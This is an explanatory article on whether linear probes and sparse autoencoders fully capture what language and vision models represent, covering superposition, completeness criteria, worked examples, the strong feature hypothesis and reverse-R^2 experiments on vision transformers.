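# Do linear probes and sparse autoencoders give complete accounts of what a model represents?

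## How probes and sparse autoencoders read a model

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two interpretability methods for finding out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. Both start from the long lists of numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. A linear probe uses these numbers to predict one property that a researcher has chosen beforehand, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same numbers into many candidate components, most of them inactive on any given input, and researchers don't have to name the components first. Researchers disagree about how much of a model either method captures, partly because a "complete" account could cover all the information in the numbers or only the information the model uses.

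### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector separately. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe it, each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back:

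$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{output of layer } \ell$$

Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream because it carries the accumulated result of all earlier layers, whereas the output of one attention or MLP layer contains only that layer's contribution. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes this difference. A readout at one layer still misses any property that the model computes only in later layers.

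The individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, to explain why. Applying a random invertible linear transformation to all of these vectors and undoing it in the weights that follow would produce a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. The same holds for the residual stream, so researchers look for meaningful directions in it, each a fixed combination of coordinates.

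### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is the bias. For a yes-or-no property, a logistic function turns the score $s$ into a probability. For a quantity, such as the year of an event, $s$ is the prediction. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, records the activations and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The model's weights do not change.

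Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Their probes computed one score per class, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and the paper compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, but the network rearranges that information until a linear classifier can use it. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible a property is to a linear classifier, and a property with a low score may still be present in some other form.

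Researchers score a probe on examples that they kept out of its training. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It misleads when one answer is rare, since a probe that always answers "not French" is 99% accurate on a text collection that is 1% French. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For quantities the usual measure is

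$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the prediction}}{\text{variance of the quantity}}$$

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, fitted their regression probes on 150,000 activations and computed $R^2$ on another 97,000. Their activations had fewer than 5,000 numbers each, so the probes had little room to memorise the training examples.

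The labels also determine what the probe measures, and a probe can score very well while measuring something the researcher did not intend. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians, the probe may detect political content more broadly, so that it would also respond to the name of a party. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may only distinguish people from everything else.

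### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature is a property that the model itself represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The hypothesis concerns only this last step. The model may use a complicated function of a sentence's words to compute whether the sentence is sarcastic, but under the hypothesis, the result is represented by how far the activation extends along one direction.

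A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly tracks many more properties than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readout for an overlapping feature also changes slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to see when superposition would occur. The networks stored extra features, with some interference, when each feature was rarely active. If many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones, on perpendicular directions. The idea has precedents in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements.

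Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two yes-or-no features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Only the first feature is on when $h$ is 1, only the second is on when $h$ is −1, and both or neither are on when $h$ is 0. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are on in 1 of every 400 inputs on average. A rule that counts the first feature as on whenever $h$ is positive then reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.95. The best linear prediction of that feature from $h$ reaches 0.5, however rare the features are, because it cannot treat the negative values of $h$ caused by the second feature as zero.

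Both methods rely on this picture, though to different degrees. If a researcher applies a probe to the sum above, the score (leaving out the bias) is $f_1 (w \cdot d_1) + f_2 (w \cdot d_2) + \dots$, and the probe succeeds if $w$ lines up with the direction of the wanted feature and is nearly perpendicular to the others. The rest of the activation can have any structure that does not interfere with this score. An SAE requires a much stronger assumption, that the whole activation is a sum of directions with few of them active at a time. Engels and colleagues point to circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models as evidence against the simplest form of this assumption.

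### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the value of one latent, a unit of the SAE. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latent values to zero, so $\hat{h}$ is a constant plus a few scaled directions. This has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features. The equations do not guarantee that a latent matches a feature of the model.

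Training requires activations but no labels. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE accepts in exchange for sparsity. Reconstruction alone would not be enough. With more latents than dimensions, endless combinations of latent values produce the same activation, and the sparsity term is there to favour combinations with few active latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix, which is possible only because most of the answer should be zero.

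The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original ReLU design sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking the values that remain. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent, and it penalises the number of active latents directly.

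Researchers describe the resulting dictionary by its size, which they set before training, and its L0, the average number of latents active on one input. One SAE that Engels and colleagues examined, for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is $R^2$ applied to whole activations, or 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. A larger dictionary or a higher L0 generally raises explained variance, so interpreting a value such as 0.8 requires knowing both.

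Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms that are more powerful than this single-step encoder at finding sparse combinations. They decided against them, partly because SAEs are easier to train on very large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP layer, so its ability to recover features should be similar to the model's own. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it.

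### A worked example

Suppose that a model's activations have only three numbers and that two features account for them. "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "question" has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.48. On one token, French has the value 2 and question has the value 1. The activation is

$$2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 2.2,\ 0.8)$$

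A probe for French could use the French direction as its weights, with no bias. The score is then 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2.48. Interference from the question feature makes this 0.48 too high. Training on labelled examples can correct the error. The weights (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) give 1 on the French direction and 0 on the question direction, so on this activation they give the right value, 0.72 + 1.76 − 0.48 = 2. This works because there are only two feature directions in three dimensions. In a space crowded with features whose directions point every way, no useful weight vector gives 0 on all the features other than French. Even when the probe's output is exact, it contains no information about the question feature.

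An SAE with two latents can use these same two directions as its dictionary. If its encoder weights are (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) for the first latent and (−0.8, 0.6, 0.8) for the second, with all biases at zero, the latent values are 2 and 1, the decoder returns (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), and the reconstruction error is zero. With the same weights, a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep only the first latent and return (1.2, 1.6, 0). The error would be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the question feature. An L1 penalty causes a smaller error. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the second latent held at 1, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 1.9 instead of 2.

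The example makes the SAE's task easier in one respect, because it supplies the right dictionary. In practice, training has to find the directions from the activations alone.

### Chosen questions and learned lists

Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in earnest in 2023, although Lamsiyah and colleagues trace a precedent to work on sentence embeddings in 2018. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a single MLP layer with 512 neurons, trained on eight billion activations. Dictionaries have since grown to 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12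 million of the Claude latents are ever active. Shi and colleagues caution that the size of a dictionary is weak evidence of how many features a model has.

Nobody specifies in advance what each latent should respond to, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step by having a language model describe each latent from passages that activated it, then use the description to predict the latent's values on other text. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description had no predictive value.

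Alain and Bengio phrase the question behind every probe as "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?", and a researcher has to fill in the blank. Properties that nobody thinks of go unmeasured. Probably nobody would have thought to train a probe for words beginning with W, for example. Much of the appeal of an SAE is that researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a large enough dictionary would be a unique and complete list of a model's features.

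But the training objective also determines which directions an SAE learns. Squared error gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, which may not be the ones that matter to the model's output. Shi and colleagues report an extreme case from 2024 work by Braun and colleagues, in which 593 of an SAE's latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output.

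## What it would mean for a readout to be complete

A readout might be called complete if it lists all of a model's features, which is the hope for a large enough dictionary. It could also be called complete if it contains all the information in an activation, rebuilds the activation accurately, or preserves the model's behaviour. A readout can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so a claim of completeness is unclear unless the researcher says which standard applies.

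### Four criteria

A readout is informationally complete if it recovers everything that is decodable from the activations $h$. If a probe can predict a property from $h$, a probe of the same kind must be able to predict it equally well from the readout. Researchers have to fix the kind of probe in advance, because a powerful enough probe can predict properties that the model doesn't represent. Gurnee and colleagues imagine using GPT-3 as a probe on another model's token embeddings. GPT-3 could predict any property of the text by computing it from the embeddings, whether or not the other model represents it.

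A readout is reconstructively complete if it rebuilds the activations with an explained variance above a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. SAEs are trained directly for reconstruction, while a single linear probe isn't designed for it, since it outputs only one number.

A readout has a complete inventory if it lists every feature of the model. A dictionary's coverage is the share of a stated set of features that have a matching latent. Completeness is hard to check because nobody has a full list of a real language model's features to compare a dictionary with.

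Functional completeness means that the readout preserves everything the model uses for its behaviour. To test an SAE for this, researchers replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$, let the model run on and compare the results. A common measure is the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For $L_{\text{ablated}}$, researchers replace the activation with zeros or with its average value. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as it did with its own activations, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than the ablation.

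An exact copy of the activation would meet three of these criteria without explaining anything. It would fail only the inventory criterion, because its coordinates need not correspond to features. Interpretability researchers therefore care most about the inventory, which is also the hardest criterion to check.

### A two-number example

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, $10a$ and $b$. The features $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of one another. The first number has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1, for a total of 101. An account that lists only $a$ rebuilds the activation as $(10a, 0)$, and its explained variance is

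$$1 - \frac{1}{101} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

If the model has to give one answer when $b$ is +1 and another when it is −1, it will be right only half the time using this reconstruction, even though the reconstruction looks excellent. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads $b$ without error, from a direction that carries about 1% of the variance, but its output contains no information about $a$.

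Whether the missing 1% matters depends on the layers that follow. If they don't use $b$, the account that lists only $a$ is functionally complete, though informationally incomplete. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 100, $b$ may well dominate the output. The activations have the same variance in both cases.

An SAE could also learn four latents, one for each combination of $a$ and $b$, with exactly one active on each input. The reconstruction would be perfect, so a model running on it would behave exactly as before. But no latent would represent $a$ or $b$ alone.

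| Account | Explained variance | Decodable from it | Features with their own entry | Behaviour it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | 99% | $a$ | $a$ | anything that depends on $a$ alone |
| Only $b$ (the probe) | 1% | $b$ | $b$ | anything that depends on $b$ alone |
| One latent per combination | 100% | $a$ and $b$ | none | all |

The kind of probe matters even here. An MLP layer could easily compute from the activation whether $a$ and $b$ are equal, but no linear probe gets more than three of the four combinations right, and the best linear prediction of the product $ab$ has an $R^2$ of 0. Researchers met a problem of this form in a transformer trained to predict Othello moves. As Gurnee and colleagues recount, the original study could find the board state only with nonlinear probes. Later work showed that the model did represent the board linearly, in terms of whether a disc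 belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on that property and on whose turn it is, in the same way that "equal" depends on $a$ and $b$.

A system can use information that no practical probe can read. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation depends on each intermediate result, but the encryption is designed to stop anyone from reading it. This is a worst case, and probably an unlikely one for language models. Computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

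With real SAEs, reconstruction and function improve together but at different rates, so one improvement can't be calculated from the other. Leask and colleagues list eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. From the smallest dictionary (768 latents) to the largest (98,304), the mean squared error fell 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14. The loss recovered, relative to replacing the activations with zeros, rose from 0.915 to 0.980, so the unrecovered part shrank by 76%.

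### What a successful probe supports

The probe for $b$ succeeds, so $b$ is linearly decodable. For the account to be complete, it must leave out no property the model represents. Training more probes can add properties to the account, but it can't show that none are missing. In the example, a researcher could subtract the activation's component along the probe's direction and find that 99% of the variance remained. That would show that the account was incomplete, but not what was missing.

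Even a single neuron can score well as a detector of one feature and still respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of academic papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles detected, was above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated the neuron, and the rest were section headings. The researchers had drawn their negative examples at random, so section headings were too rare in the sample to lower the score much. They consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature, because that requires ruling out very rare triggers.

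A probe can also find a property that the model doesn't represent as a unit. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model with one direction for red and another for triangle. Suppose that each has the value 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe for "red triangle" can add the two values and subtract 1.5:

- red triangle: 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5
- red square: 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5
- blue triangle: 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5
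- blue square: 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5

Suppose a model has separate features for "red" and "triangle", and a linear probe combines them so that only red triangles get a positive score. The probe is perfectly accurate, but a researcher who therefore added "red triangle" to an inventory of the model's features would be listing one the model doesn't have.

In this simple case, comparing activations would show whether the model has a dedicated direction for red triangles. One can take the activation for a red triangle, subtract those for a red square and a blue triangle, and add the one for a blue square. The result is zero if the model has only the two directions. If it also has a dedicated direction for red triangles, the result is that direction. Real properties are harder to test this way because researchers rarely have such closely matched inputs and may not know which parts to look for. Gurnee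 and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, and they suggest that a model would probably represent "living female soccer player" by combining such neurons with one for the sport. A probe restricted to one neuron would then do badly and a probe with three would do well, but the same results would be expected if the whole property were a single feature in superposition.

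### Unique, complete and atomic units

Leask and colleagues require more than completeness. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes all the necessary features) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active latent. Both reconstruct the inputs equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is unique. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they aren't atomic, since each combines a colour with a shape. The difference in dictionary size grows quickly as attributes are added. With three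 attributes of ten values each, a dictionary needs 30 latents for the values or 1,000 for the combinations.

Based on their experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma 2, Leask and colleagues doubt that an SAE of any one size finds canonical units. They are unsure whether such units exist.

Even with a canonical list, researchers might not know how its entries work together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the sets of latents active at the same time. On synthetic inputs to a toy model, the sets behaved like simple collections of features. On natural text, controlled changes in meaning did not produce matching changes in the set of active latents. Someone who knew every latent's label could therefore still misjudge what a change in the active set meant.

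### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope for a complete inventory rests on an assumption about how neural networks work. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space, while in the strong version all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many features that are directions is poor evidence that there are no other kinds.

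A further assumption, monosemanticity, is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this and the strong version were both true, a large enough catalogue of directions would be a complete description of the model. Researchers could then, in principle, check each one for danger, a strategy known as enumerative safety.

One of Smith's objections to this picture is that there may be no natural set of simple concepts to list. For example, "dog" may not be a simple concept, since "greyhound" could be either a separate concept or a part of it. A larger dictionary can always draw finer distinctions, until it has one latent for every training example, which would be useless.

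Another objection is that a network could have variables that exist only inside its computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, and this would reveal little about a counter. The same method can mislead when a latent has different roles in different contexts. Smith saw latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within a particular circuit, but the examples that activated them most strongly over the whole dataset suggested something more specific.

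His most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of many small mechanisms working together, with no internal statement of the rule. Some knowledge has to be implicit in this way, because a system that needed an explicit representation of every rule it followed would also need rules for using those representations, and so on without end. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. The preference appears in the result of the search, but the reasons for it may not be stored in any one place.

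This last objection counts heavily against a catalogue of features as a description of a whole model, but less against a readout of one layer. The rule for knights could be spread across the weights, so no activation contains it. A readout could then preserve everything in the activation, and all the behaviour that depends on it, without listing the rule. Omitting the rule would be a failure only if someone had presented the readout as an account of everything the model can do.

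Readers of the essay asked whether anyone could test the strong hypothesis. One pointed out that current techniques can't distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear function but didn't fit the hypothesis would be counterevidence, and cited the circular representations as an example. He also conceded that the hypothesis was vague, which makes it hard to refute because its defenders can always widen the definition of a feature. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He thought far fewer researchers held it by then.

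A pragmatic reply is that a decomposition only has to serve a stated purpose. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Smith likewise considers SAEs useful as approximate tools for exploration, without supposing that they find a model's true variables. This is a good defence of SAEs for finding examples of something, such as a latent that responds to insults. But it doesn't justify concluding that a model has no representation of deception because the dictionary has no latent for it. That conclusion requires a complete inventory, at least for deception.

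### Decodable and causally effective

Neuroscientists face a similar question when they decide whether a pattern of brain activity represents something. According to Lampinen and colleagues, many of them take the pragmatic view that the information must be reliably decodable from the activity, and that intervening on the activity must change behaviour in the expected way. For example, if a pattern represents a stimulus, reactivating it should produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent.

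In the two-number example, a researcher would change the second number from −1 to +1 and see whether the output changed accordingly. If it didn't, $b$ would be decodable but would not count as a representation. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted people's gender, occupation and whether they were alive, but removing individual neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. They suggest that the model had computed the facts earlier, or that other neurons could compensate. So a model may still use the information even when intervening on one unit has little effect.

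The two conditions make individual entries on a list more trustworthy, but they don't show that the list is complete, because researchers can intervene only on candidates they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the usual methods of finding candidates favour signals with high variance, and that features with similar roles can have very unequal variance in trained networks. An intervention can also be so strong that it overrides other mechanisms, making the one under study seem to be the only cause of a behaviour when it is one of several.

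### The scope of a claim

Anyone claiming that a readout is complete needs to state which layer it covers. Gurnee and colleagues note that their sparse probes can't detect features that a model builds up over several layers. A readout of one token's activation also misses information held at other positions, which later attention layers may bring in.

A claim of completeness also needs a stated range of inputs. Suppose that in the two-number example $b$ is +1 on all but one input in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 inputs would have about a 90% chance of containing no exception. An account that treated $b$ as a constant would explain 99.9996% of the variance over all inputs but fail on every exception. This omission would be especially serious if $b$ marked a rare but dangerous situation.

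Researchers also have to say which features they expect an inventory to contain. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties, from programming languages to the occupations of famous people. A dictionary could cover all of them and still omit most of what the model represents. Researchers can't use "all the features of the model" as a standard until they can identify features without relying on the readout under test.

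Finally, the tolerance depends on the measure as well as the threshold. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary of Leask and colleagues loses 8.5% relative to setting the activations to zero, but 12.4% relative to setting them to their average. Averages over many tokens can also hide the complete loss of a rare behaviour. In the original two-number example, the account that lists only $a$ would pass with a tolerance of 1% of the variance, but would fail with a tolerance of 1% in the accuracy of each behaviour if any behaviour depended on $b$.

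## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Some limits of probes and SAEs follow from mathematics alone. A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, and an SAE with exactly the right feature directions can still give the wrong feature values. Theory also gives reasons to expect linear readouts to work on transformers, under conditions that real models may only partly meet.

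### Probes without limits

Suppose that a researcher could use any function as a probe and had unlimited data to train it. Let $X$ be the input text, $T$ a property of the text and $h$ the activation. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since the model computes $h$ from $X$ alone,

$$I(T; h) \le I(T; X)$$

An activation $h$ is computed from the text, so it contains no more information about the property than the text does. If every text produces a different activation, $h$ contains exactly as much information as the text, because an unrestricted probe could work out which text produced $h$ and then compute the property from that text. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to language models in 2020. When every text has a different activation, an unrestricted probe's score depends only on the text, so the probe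 would do as well on an untrained network that kept all texts distinct as on a trained one.

Informational completeness would also become trivial. The text determines the activation, so a copy of the text would count as a complete readout of every layer. A probe's score is informative only because the probe is limited. A high score for a linear probe shows that the property is linearly decodable. Researchers often go further and infer that the model has organised its activations around the property.

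### Linear probes on random networks

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that this inference is unsafe, because a linear probe can also succeed on a wide enough network with random weights. Suppose that the target $y$ is the horizontal position of an object in an image $x$, and that the network computes $d$ randomly chosen nonlinear functions of the image, $\psi_1(x), \dots, \psi_d(x)$. Many smooth targets are equal to a weighted average over all the functions that the network could have drawn:

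$$y(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\beta\, \psi(x)]$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight that belongs to each function. A linear probe can estimate this average from the $d$ functions actually drawn, in the way that a poll estimates the opinion of a population from a sample:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i\, \psi_i(x)$$

The estimate is right on average over the random draws, and its expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$. $K$ is the largest size that any of the functions can reach, and $R$ measures how complicated the target is for functions of this kind. With $k$ targets the expected errors add up to at most $kK^2R^2/d$. It follows that the total error stays below a tolerance $e$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

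$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{e\,\delta}$$

For two targets with $K = 1$ and $R = 2$, a tolerance of 0.01 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives a bound of 16,000 functions, though far fewer may be enough. The bound is finite for any target that such an average can express, and the argument does not depend on training.

### Predicting the activation from the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose also running the prediction in reverse, from the factors that generated the data (such as the positions of objects) to the whole activation. If a linear function of the factors explains most of the variance in the activations, they call the representation a linear world model of those factors.

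Let $y$ now be the list of factors, and split the activation into

$$h = Ay + \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with the factors. The best linear prediction of $h$ from $y$ is $Ay + \mu$, so the prediction error is $\varepsilon$. Because $Ay$ and $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. If $V_y$ and $V_\varepsilon$ are these two variances, each summed over all coordinates, the reverse $R^2$ is

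$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{V_\varepsilon}{V_y + V_\varepsilon} = \frac{V_y}{V_y + V_\varepsilon}$$

Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1. Two hold the two factors, and the other 98 hold unrelated information. A linear probe recovers both factors without error, so the ordinary (forward) $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 2/100.

The reverse $R^2$ is the fraction of the variance in activations that we can explain by reconstructing them from the true values of the factors. It therefore measures how close a list of factors comes to reconstructive completeness.

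A short list of factors often can't reach a reverse $R^2$ of 1 in any case. If there are $r$ linearly independent factors, $Ay$ varies along at most $r$ directions. No $r$ directions can contain more variance than the first $r$ principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along these components, from largest to smallest, then

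$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Dividing the reverse $R^2$ by this ceiling gives the share of attainable variance that the factors explain. Kutluozen and colleagues add two tests. The first, spectral concentration, measures the extent to which the $r$ leading components are linear functions of the factors. In the second, a transfer test, they train a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and test it under another.

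### A simulation and six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measures on small networks whose inputs were computed from two known factors, using a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions. Some networks kept their random weights, and others were trained to make the factors available to a linear readout. The forward $R^2$ of the random networks was close to 1 at widths of about 100 and above, so probing could not distinguish them from the trained networks at those widths.

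At a width of 1,024, the trained networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000 both with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.9935 with weight decay, 0.7841 without it, and about 0.2 for random networks. Weight decay probably has this effect because a readout needs large weights to amplify a low-variance direction, so penalising them pushes the factors towards high-variance directions. Spectral concentration was less reliable in the simulation, because for random networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024.

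The main experiment used six pretrained vision transformers and 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a western one. Each scene contained four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 factors. For comparison, the researchers also probed each architecture with random weights. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the trained model and the second is for the random one.

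| Model | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 |
| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |

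Training adds structure that random weights lack, and the reverse measure shows this much more clearly than the forward one. Still, probes that decode the positions almost perfectly leave at least 74% of the variance unexplained. Some unexplained variance is expected, because the scenes also varied in the direction each person faced and in skin colour. Positions can be decoded better from the largest of the three DINOv3 models than from the smallest, but they account for a smaller share of the largest model's variance.

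The random baseline's score also depends on how researchers fit the probe. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the random DINOv3 base model had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, that score doubled to 0.66, while the trained model's score hardly changed.

On simpler images, the random network can score higher on the reverse measure. For dSprites, a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, the reverse $R^2$ of DINOv3 base was 0.09 after training and 0.61 with random weights. The position and size of one shape account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a network that only passes on its input scores well. A high score on these tests is therefore necessary for a linear world model but not sufficient. Kutluozen and colleagues also found that, for two of six combinations of model and dataset, whether the trained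 or the random network scored higher depended on how they coded the factors as numbers.

A low reverse $R^2$ is also ambiguous. A factor that the model encodes faithfully along a curve can score low because a linear prediction misses most of it. Factors in superposition or on low-variance directions also score low. In a language model with thousands of features, any one would have a tiny reverse $R^2$ even if its direction were perfectly clean. The measure is more useful for judging a whole list of factors than for deciding whether one probe has found a real feature.

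### When the data determine a dictionary

SAEs avoid the choice of factors, but they have to find both the directions and the feature values from the activations. Write the linear representation hypothesis as $h = Df$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $f$ contains the feature values. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Df = (DM)(M^{-1}f)$$

so a different dictionary with different values produces the same activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use this to explain why recovering features requires a further assumption, usually sparsity.

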